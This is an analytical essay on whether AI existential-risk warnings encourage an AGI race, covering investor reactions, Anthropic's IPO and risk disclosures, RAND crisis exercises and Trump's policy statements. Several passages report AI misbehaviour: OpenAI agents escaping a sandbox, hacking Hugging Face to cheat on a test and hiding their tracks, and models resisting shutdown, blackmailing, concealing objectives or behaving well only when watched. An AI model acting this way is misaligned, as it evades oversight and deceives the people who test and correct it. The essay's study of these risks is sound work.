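In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British writer Richard Seymour calls existential-risk warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such a critic accepts a company's inflated claims about its product's power, complains that so much power is dangerous, and spreads the claims further. Seymour thinks insiders who talk about extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He considers the danger a fantasy, partly because he thinks a language model has no more goals of its own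 than a thermostat.

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue AI win press coverage and impress potential investors. Marx thinks AI companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat.

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the most careful version of this argument. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real, but jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not", because the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history.

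Serazio points out that Elon Musk and others signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on the most powerful AI, and that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since. This fits his argument, but AI also became far more capable in those years, which would have attracted investors anyway. Better evidence comes from a commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) took it to suggest that AI might kill everyone. The company evidently didn't expect a hint of danger to put customers off.

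### Why sincerity doesn't settle it

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) distinguishes three cynical explanations: that companies want to hype their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get regulations that only a few big companies could satisfy. He thinks these explanations are clearly false and gives three replies.

1. Experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.
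2. Company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.
3. A plot like this would be "incredibly dumb".

Some of the people who gave warnings also lost or risked losing money by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

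Academics can also benefit from excitement about AI, since it brings them grants and students. But it is hard to explain why someone would give up a fortune to advertise a former employer. The warnings have also caused the companies plenty of trouble. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, said Anthropic's planned share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

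Alexander's evidence about motives is therefore strong, but a sincere warning can still make a product more attractive. A mechanic who honestly tells a customer that a car is too fast for ordinary drivers may help sell it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio's argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The race depends on what investors conclude, which a survey of researchers can't measure.

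The critics also disagree with people like Coxon about whether the power is real. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply to the criti-hype charge, Leigh Phillips says that Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two of the charge's main proponents, regard AI as just elaborate autocomplete. Phillips thinks recent events make that view hard to maintain. Shortly before Coxon resigned, the public learned that a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, despite explicit instructions not to go online. Those agents did much more than complete sentences, whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

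If the power is real, correcting exaggerated claims won't stop warnings from attracting money.

*AGI Hype*, a forum post, argues that talk of extinction helps companies raise money and distracts policymakers from more ordinary problems. One reader replied that AGI was close and could cause extinction, and that people should therefore stop building it. The reader complained that policymakers and funders seemed to ignore that conclusion. The friend in Karnofsky's story also ignores it.

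Some people other than investors do respond to the danger in these warnings. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the fear of it may help the movement against the big technology companies. A post on X warning of the danger could therefore attract investors to a company and also provoke protests against it.

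### The market after a call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement. He began by writing that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He then argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer. One of his fears was that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk agreed that development should slow down.

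An investor who mainly heard that AI was about to become incredibly powerful should have bought AI shares on Monday morning. Most seem to have done the opposite, at least with the companies that sell the equipment. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, and Xinhua's Chinese-language service give these changes for the day:

| Shares | Connection with AI | Change on 14 September |
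|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Intel | Makes chips | −5.6% |
| Micron | Makes memory chips | −5.3% |
| Nvidia | Makes the leading chips for training AI | −3.4% |
| S&P 500 index | Large American companies of all kinds | −0.5% |
| Adobe | Sells software that AI might replace | +5.3% |
| Intuit | Sells software that AI might replace | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | Sells software that AI might replace | +7.8% |

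Three of the companies that build AI and buy most of the chips also rose. By late morning, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, since communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes them, finished 2.8% higher. *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that rise and a 1.7% fall in technology shares.

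Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the profits from the ones they have, which leaves them with more cash. Amazon's cash flow had surged this way when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia, however, would get fewer orders if the companies stopped building.

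On this explanation, investors were mostly thinking about who would spend less, and on what. The rise in software shares also fits, because those shares had fallen earlier on fears that AI would take the companies' customers, and a slowdown would give the companies longer to adapt. Investors could have moved prices this way without having any opinion about extinction.

Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought spending might not fall at all. He argued that Meta and others could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, and that China wasn't slowing down. Z.AI, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised $5 billion over the weekend. Investors who agreed with Ives could have bought Meta shares because they expected the company to gain on its rivals, a motive much closer to racing. The rise in Meta's share price is consistent with both explanations.

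Investors had other worries that Monday. Brent crude oil reached nearly $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that week. These worries could easily explain the small fall in the overall market, but they don't obviously explain why chipmakers fell while software companies rose. SoftBank also had its own problem. Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay SoftBank's chance to sell its stake.

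The more serious difficulty is that Amodei described a danger and proposed a slowdown in the same essay. Investors may well have decided that AI was more powerful than they had thought and still sold Nvidia shares because they expected the company to sell fewer chips. The share in the earlier example was worth less after the warning for the same reason. A fall of 3.4% is also not very unusual for Nvidia, so one day's fall is weak evidence.

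Luria doubted there would be a slowdown, since no laboratory had stopped training models. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. If many investors shared his doubts, a slowdown they believed in could have had a much bigger effect.

### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares well before the September warnings. On 1 June, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) spoofed what the lawyers might write. In the spoof, the company advises investors to consider the "terminal value" of its assets, then regrets its choice of words.

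Extinction would eliminate a company's terminal value, the part of its estimated worth that comes from the distant future. Terminal value often makes up most of the value of a fast-growing company.

Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages covered risks. Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It added that the danger was greatest if people misused such systems, weaponized them or gave them a high degree of autonomy.

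Anthropic also disclosed more specific problems. In tests, its models had tried to resist shutdown and had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. They were getting better at hiding their objectives, which might make it harder for the company to measure how well aligned they were. A catastrophe caused by AI might also be too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover. Shareholders have a financial reason to care about this risk that doesn't apply to extinction, because survivors could seek to make Anthropic pay for the damage.

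Nolan includes possible nationalisation among the political risks, which complicates the idea that investors would pay for a share of the prize. If AGI gave whoever controlled it power over everyone else, a government might not let shareholders keep it.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also quotes the filing on AI's benefits. Anthropic placed AI among "the most consequential technologies in human history" and expected it to transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet had. So investors didn't need to infer from the warning how powerful AI might be.

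American law requires companies to tell buyers of new shares what could go wrong. A company can be sued if it leaves out an important risk, and it loses little by listing one that never happens. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to list extinction as a risk even if nobody thought it would help sell shares. The State of AI, a website about the industry, contrasts this disclosure with the company's earlier public warnings, which it says did Anthropic little harm and helped it stand out from its competitors.

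Because disclosure is compulsory, the warning in the prospectus is poor evidence that Anthropic was using fear as marketing. Investors also know that risk sections are long and pessimistic, so they may have paid less attention to an extinction warning on one of those 94 pages than to Coxon's posts. Anthropic still chose its wording. It reported that others had raised concerns and gave no probability. Amodei himself has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

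### The flotation

The warning didn't stop people from buying. The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO* reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), citing the SEC filing, says it sold 980 million for $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the same total, which beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June.

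Trading began the next day, and the shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) confirms the rise. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% the same day.

The 17% gain is less impressive than it sounds. Banks often price new shares below what the market would pay, so that the first buyers make a quick profit. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Anyone who bought at the opening price and held until the close lost about 13%. The shares were down about another 6% in premarket trading the next morning.

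Demand was still clearly strong. The higher price and larger number of shares are better evidence of this than the first day's trading, because Anthropic set both after investors had had three weeks to read about extinction. But those investors could also read about its revenue and plans, and many were probably using Claude at work, so nobody can tell how much they would have paid if the listed risks had been less dramatic.

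The pricing argument and simple disbelief could each explain both events. According to the pricing argument, investors react to a slowdown but not to extinction because a slowdown reduces profits that shareholders would live to collect. But an investor who thought the talk of extinction was nonsense would also have sold Nvidia in September and bought Anthropic in November. Distinguishing the two explanations would require asking investors what they believed, or comparing the prices of similar companies that gave different warnings. OpenAI's prospectus may eventually allow a rough comparison if its lawyers write about extinction differently.

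Amodei also promised, as he rang the opening bell at the flotation, that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. Buyers presumably would have offered less if they had expected this promise to cost them much. They may have shared Luria's doubts, or thought that a careful company would do better in the long run.

Max Tegmark, who campaigns to stop the race, accused Anthropic of telling investors something different from what it told the public. He said that the industry's leaders warned in public that AI able to improve itself could cause human extinction, while boasting to prospective investors that this ability was their "competitive advantage". Tegmark isn't a neutral witness, but if he is right, investors heard about the commercial value of self-improving AI directly from the people selling the shares,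 and would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Anthropic's flotation matters more to the race than a day's movement in share prices. When investors sold Nvidia shares in September, other investors bought them, and Nvidia lost no cash. In November, buyers paid Anthropic $81.3 billion for its shares, about 44,000 times what Peter Thiel gave DeepMind's founders to get started. Those buyers had to expect a profit, but they didn't have to believe in AGI.

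## What security officials hear

Unlike investors, governments can start a national AGI programme, stop a rival from buying chips, or give a favoured company secret data. Military and intelligence officials advise on all these decisions, so a few of them may influence the AGI race more than millions of voters do.

### A profession that thinks about rivals

Karnofsky worried about this audience more than any other. In his 2023 essay, he described government culture as particularly obsessed with staying ahead of other countries, and summed up its attitude as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He thought officials were much less interested in dangers to the whole world, such as pandemics.

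The job could produce this attitude even in officials who personally fear extinction. A defence ministry has to deter or defeat particular enemies, so it compares its strength with theirs. A new weapon that only China has is a serious problem for the Pentagon, but a disaster that hurts America and China equally doesn't change the balance between them. An official who judged AGI only by that balance would count the advantage of getting it first and ignore the catastrophe, which cancels out as it does in Tan's model.

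Security officials also prepare for the worst a rival might do. Suppose an intelligence agency sees a 10% chance that China will have AGI within three years. The agency would be blamed much more for being unprepared if China succeeded than for preparing needlessly. A warning that AGI may be near can therefore move the agency to act even if its own analysts think the warning is probably wrong. The same reasoning should make officials worry about a 10% chance of losing control of their own AGI, but they are used to looking for threats from abroad.

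It is also unclear whose job it would be to prevent human extinction if no enemy intends it. Defence ministries deal with enemies and health ministries with disease, while ministries of science and trade often want more AI.

A warning can also change which officials make the decisions. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued that the apparent urgency of controlling superintelligence makes AI a national security issue, which moves decisions to bodies such as America's National Security Council and the G7. These bodies tend to focus on great-power competition and the economic security of rich countries. He feared that belief in imminent superintelligence could also push the United States towards harsher limits on chip sales to China. He considered that belief speculative, but it could shift decisions in this way even if it is false.

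People who want to warn officials about a problem may describe something those officials would like to own. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, all as capable as the top 1% of human ones. A senator could easily have concluded that America needed such a model before China got one.

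Aguirre makes a stronger claim than Karnofsky. He writes that there is "no doubt" that when certain military and national security leaders discuss a very powerful and catastrophically risky technology behind closed doors, they concentrate on "how do we get this first?" and not on how to avoid the risks. He doesn't say how he knows this.

Karnofsky and Aguirre are well connected, but their claims are testimony, and neither names a meeting or an official. Both already believed that racing was a serious danger, which may have made them more likely to notice and remember officials who wanted to race.

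Aguirre does point to one public example. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This is better evidence that some people in Washington want to race. But Aguirre found surprisingly little justification for the recommendation in the commission's report, so it is hard to tell whether warnings about AGI influenced it.

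### Officials in simulated crises

RAND has run exercises in which people play senior American officials during an AI crisis. Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders took part. Each run lasts about two hours. The players get a briefing, recommend a response to the president, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

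*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to an AGI race. Players first heard from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it had passed a threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

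Players' recommendations depended on which danger they emphasised. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American AI. They often suggested investing more money, relaxing energy regulations or letting companies use classified data. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

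In the exercise, players who believed in the prize tended to favor racing, while those who believed in the danger tended to favor restraint. This is some evidence against the idea that danger itself makes officials race. A warning that conveys both could move an official either way, depending on which they find more convincing. But RAND didn't assign the players' beliefs, so those who already distrusted China may have played down the safety risks because they wanted to compete.

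Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how much the choice of enemy matters. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

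| Who the players thought was responsible | What they wanted to do | How they would treat China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Respond assertively to an act of war | Try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Ask it to join |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks before the AI could spread | Cooperate quickly |

The players saw these responses as incompatible, since America could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China for help with a rogue AI. Players in all four runs considered cooperation with China vital once they knew an AI was responsible. They wanted the government to set up a private channel for discussing such threats before any crisis.

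Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The officials included former deputy secretaries, civil servants and military officers. One of the four groups consisted entirely of officials, so the interest in cooperation didn't come only from analysts at think tanks.

Officials can evidently recognise a shared danger, at least in a game. But a briefing told participants for certain that the AI was out of control, which gave them a big advantage over officials who hear real warnings about AGI. RAND also invited some participants because they had shown an interest in AI, and its staff summarised the discussions without counting votes.

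The players also wanted ways to deter China and other countries from taking advantage of the crisis. In every run, at least some wanted plans to develop and deploy AI quickly as a defence against future attacks. This may be sensible, but it means even a disaster caused by AI can give officials a reason to build more of it.

RAND has also studied misuse. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 people, including senior officials. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several countries and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Players wanted better biological surveillance and early warning more than any other capability. One of the main issues their recommendations depended on was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

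Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one table-top exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). The officials played cabinet ministers facing criminals who were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made FlowGPT.

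That support made the danger harder to deal with. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and undermining a strategic asset, and the officials could not reliably assess the model's risks without the company's help. A government that responded to an AGI warning by funding its own champion could easily end up in the same position. It would have entered the race to stay safe, but would then have a political reason to ignore evidence that its own project was dangerous.

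None of these exercises compared officials who had heard an existential-risk warning with similar officials who hadn't. RAND designed its American series to find out what information, abilities and plans a government would need in a crisis. A direct test would brief one group of officials on loss of control and another on ordinary AI progress, then ask both how much they wanted to spend on AGI.

### Future elites in China

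China's future leaders may hear existential-risk warnings as something other than warnings. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, whose graduates often become influential. About 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and 64% disagreed. Most expected AI to do more good than harm, and 43% opposed a six-month pause on large AI systems, while 35% supported one.

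Still, 61% of the students rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. At least 43% of all the students must have rejected it without agreeing that AI could be an extinction-level threat. So a government may not need to convince its rival that AI could cause extinction before the two can cooperate on safety.

The survey respondents were students, not officials, and AI has improved enormously since. Corvino and Li note that support for cooperation matched the Chinese government's position. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, so some may have chosen the safe answer.

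### Trump's response in autumn 2026

President Trump decides what to do with security officials' advice, and he has spoken about AI far more openly than they have. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he said America was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears of "things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

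Eight days later, Trump mocked predictions of an AI apocalypse and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's efforts and keep America in the lead. He called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but didn't explain what powers the new body would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

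Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the AI task force. This looks like what O'Shaughnessy feared, a decision about AI moving to people who deal with foreign threats. But the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, also helps lead the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump also promised to consult consumers, religious organisations and others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), which the Manhattan Project did not do.

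By November Trump sounded more open to regulation. When a CBS interviewer asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable. He also said "I don't mind guardrails" and was willing to work on them with Democrats. But he didn't want regulation to leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)).

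Rivalry is the most consistent theme. In September, Trump gave China as his reason for refusing to slow down, and in November rivalry with China still limited what he would accept. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that a government that treats technological leadership as essential to national security can oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous.

The warnings probably helped put guardrails on the agenda, since reporters were asking about a slowdown that Amodei had just proposed. Politics may explain more of the change in tone. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and most voters wanted AI to slow down.

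There is much less evidence that warnings convinced Trump that AGI was worth having. He dismissed the danger, so he had little reason to infer from it that AGI was valuable. He compared AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution and the internet, which made people rich without threatening human extinction. People warning about AI have helped spread the term "super intelligence", but companies also use it to attract investors. Trump could have learned about AI's power from the companies, from his own agencies, which had been using Mythos for months, or from the warnings he was rejecting, and his public remarks don't show which.

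His suggestion that winning would help with the risks is closer to the worry that warnings encourage racing. It implies that America would be safer racing than letting China win, which is Tan's saviour premium. Someone who believes this can accept a good deal of danger and still refuse to slow down.

### Whether warnings made governments covet AI

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused people who predict imminent AGI of bringing about what they feared. He has long argued that such predictions are badly wrong. He thinks they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He writes that governments became so "covetous" that they took the technology by force and began using unreliable systems in war.

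Marcus's main example is Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says warnings had made Hegseth want the technology more. Mock also criticises people who warn about AGI for assuming that officials respond sensibly to careful arguments. He says they imagined uncontrollable AI in detail but didn't consider what impulsive or malicious people in government might do after hearing that AI was "the hinge of history".

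Mock's criticism is useful even to someone who thinks AGI is close. A speaker may wrongly expect an official to follow the whole argument, including the part about losing control.

Hegseth is a weaker example than Marcus suggests, and even Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason for Hegseth's aggression. A defence secretary could want software that follows orders for surveillance and drones without ever having heard of AGI or extinction. The Pentagon also punished Anthropic in a way that cut off its own access to the company's models, which would be strange if it considered them vital to the nation's survival.

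The best reply to Marcus is that officials wanted AI because it worked. The National Security Agency could test Mythos itself, and the companies were selling their products to the government anyway. Marcus wrote that today's AI was "manifestly unreliable", so he had to explain governments' interest by something other than its usefulness. The more useful AI is, the less hype is needed to explain that interest. Rivalry with China would also have given officials a reason to invest in AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

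This reply doesn't completely clear the people who gave the warnings. Civilian agencies asked for Mythos when most had little information beyond the developer's account of how dangerous it was. But Anthropic was warning about a particular product's hacking ability, whereas Marcus is mainly criticising forecasts that AGI is a few years away. Such forecasts could encourage a race in a different way, by suggesting that a programme started now could succeed.

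### Officials who heard a shared danger

Some leaders have responded to warnings by looking for ways to cooperate. After meeting the heads of AI companies in 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of the threat from superintelligence, and his government organised an international summit on AI safety. China signed the summit's declaration. AI was a major topic when President Biden met Xi Jinping that November, and the two governments later held talks about it.

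Two years later, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, helped run a day-long exercise on possible futures for AI. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios.

U.S. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could threaten national security and global stability, though they were unsure when AGI would arrive or what the term meant. They also discussed how the government could prepare for a loss of control.

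Governments can hear warnings of a shared danger and still compete. In 2023, while his administration was restricting China's access to advanced chips, Biden described an Oval Office discussion about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". The restrictions might have slowed the race by holding China back, or intensified it by convincing China that it had to make its own chips. Chinese officials who heard Biden's concern had to decide whether he wanted to make everyone safer or just keep America ahead.

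## Whether a warning can convey the danger without the prize

A speaker can't decide what officials, investors or voters do with a warning, but can decide which claims to put in it and in what order. A warning meant to discourage a race should pass four tests:

1. It is true, and it doesn't mislead people by leaving something out.
2. The audience believes it.
3. It doesn't alert anyone to an advantage they could use.
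4. It still passes the other tests after several people have repeated it.

The easiest way to convince people that AI is dangerous is to describe something alarming it has done, but this may also show them what it is good for. Caveats keep a warning accurate, but people tend to drop them when they repeat the warning.

In the earlier example, a warning lowered an official's estimate of the chance that the builder would control a world-dominating AGI from 45% to 36% if the official took in all of it, but raised the estimate to 81% if only the part about power got through. Across many such officials, the warning therefore makes the prize look smaller on average only if more than 80% of them take in the part about control. Suppose each person who repeats the warning has a 90% chance of keeping that part. After two retellings, about 81% of versions still include it, so the warning makes the prize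 look slightly smaller on average. After three, only 73% do, and the prize looks larger. These numbers are invented, but they give a rough idea of how a warning can backfire even when most versions keep the part about control.

A bad first impression is also hard to correct. Convergence Analysis points out that information people first believe often keeps influencing their reasoning after someone retracts it, even if they remember the retraction well. A minister who first hears of AGI as a weapon may keep thinking of it as one. That is a reason to begin a warning with the problem of control. But the speaker in Karnofsky's story began with AI's power because the friend wouldn't otherwise have cared.

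### Naming the builder as a victim

Karnofsky's solution, in the same 2023 essay, was to tell people that misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans, including the ones who built it. He thought this had very different implications from saying that AI is dangerous in general. A general warning may make people want to build AI before others do, but hearing that the builder is also in danger gives them a reason to move slowly and work with others.

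This message does little to advertise an advantage, because anyone who believes it expects the winner of the race to lose control of the AI. Karnofsky mainly worried that people wouldn't believe it. Films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* have made the idea familiar, perhaps too familiar, and he thought people balk at anything that sounds like science fiction. He wanted speakers to explain how an AI could develop dangerous goals, so they wouldn't seem to be lazily treating it as a person.

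How a warning explains the danger may matter more than whether its verbs make AI sound human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI, only some of which described it in human terms ("how they think"). Those terms had little or no immediate effect on readers' views. But the articles were explainers, and such language might have more effect in a warning about an AI's goals.

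The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is probably the most compact version of Karnofsky's message, and it is hard to repeat without saying that the builder dies too. But in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suspect that most people will dismiss so stark a warning, because reminders of death make people defensive. Kestin and Soares surveyed newcomers at the Harvard event on the book and found that most became more worried, but these people had chosen to come and had listened for most of an hour.

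The title also expresses more certainty than many specialists have. A speaker who thinks the builder would probably lose control has to say "probably", and a confident official may treat the remaining chance of keeping control as a reason to try.

Karnofsky recommended several other messages. The one that helps with that official is that an AI might behave well only while it is being watched, so reassuring test results could be misleading. A government that understands this is less likely to treat a company's reported progress on alignment as a reason to join a race. Karnofsky also wanted AI projects to be required to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

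He wanted listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he preferred repeated conversations with people who know the speaker over what he called "viral blasts". This approach should help keep a warning intact, but it is slow, and a president rarely has time for repeated conversations about AI.

Warning that AGI's builder would also be a victim doesn't answer an official who expects a rival to build it anyway, since that official would be a victim either way. The official needs to know d, the risk that joining the race would add. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models self-interested states and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence serves them best once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the other stakes. It argues that governments increasingly recognize this harm, and cites the network of AI safety institutes that eleven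 countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. But a country can set up a safety institute and keep racing, as the United States did.

A warning about added risk is only as reliable as the speaker's estimate of d. It is also hard to repeat accurately, because people can easily shorten "our joining would make the race more dangerous" to "there is a dangerous race".

### Starting with an incident

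In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet while the company was testing how well they could exploit vulnerable software. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered this the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. The immediate consequences were limited.

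The incident happened just in time to improve a message test by Engagious, a research firm that was running focus groups on scripts about AI risk. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women were in separate groups. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies making AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

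For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the incident at Hugging Face. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this had a sizable persuasive effect on both sides. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. The firm had expected to need to start from people's existing worries about AI, but hadn't foreseen needing a real example of harm.

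Engagious published no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script, such as adding an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The result still makes sense, because a listener who distrusts Altman has no reason to believe his predictions but can believe that his company's models broke into another company, especially since admitting it embarrassed him.

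An incident is also easier to retell than an argument, because it has a culprit and a victim. But it also displays an ability, which weakens it as a warning. An intelligence agency may notice that the models broke into a real company without help. Still, they attacked a target nobody had chosen, so the story is a worse advertisement than Mythos was.

A bigger problem is that officials may blame OpenAI's engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure" and that this one wasn't truly sealed off. An official could conclude that better engineers could avoid the problem. But an OpenAI employee said it was impossible to patch everything that a creative AI might do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly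 as a security issue, but later attributed it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A speaker who wants to discourage racing should include that explanation, because officials who see only a security issue may think they can solve it by buying better security.

The speaker also shouldn't overstate the evidence. When models steal test answers, that is evidence that developers can lose control of AI, but it falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

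### Starting with everyday harms

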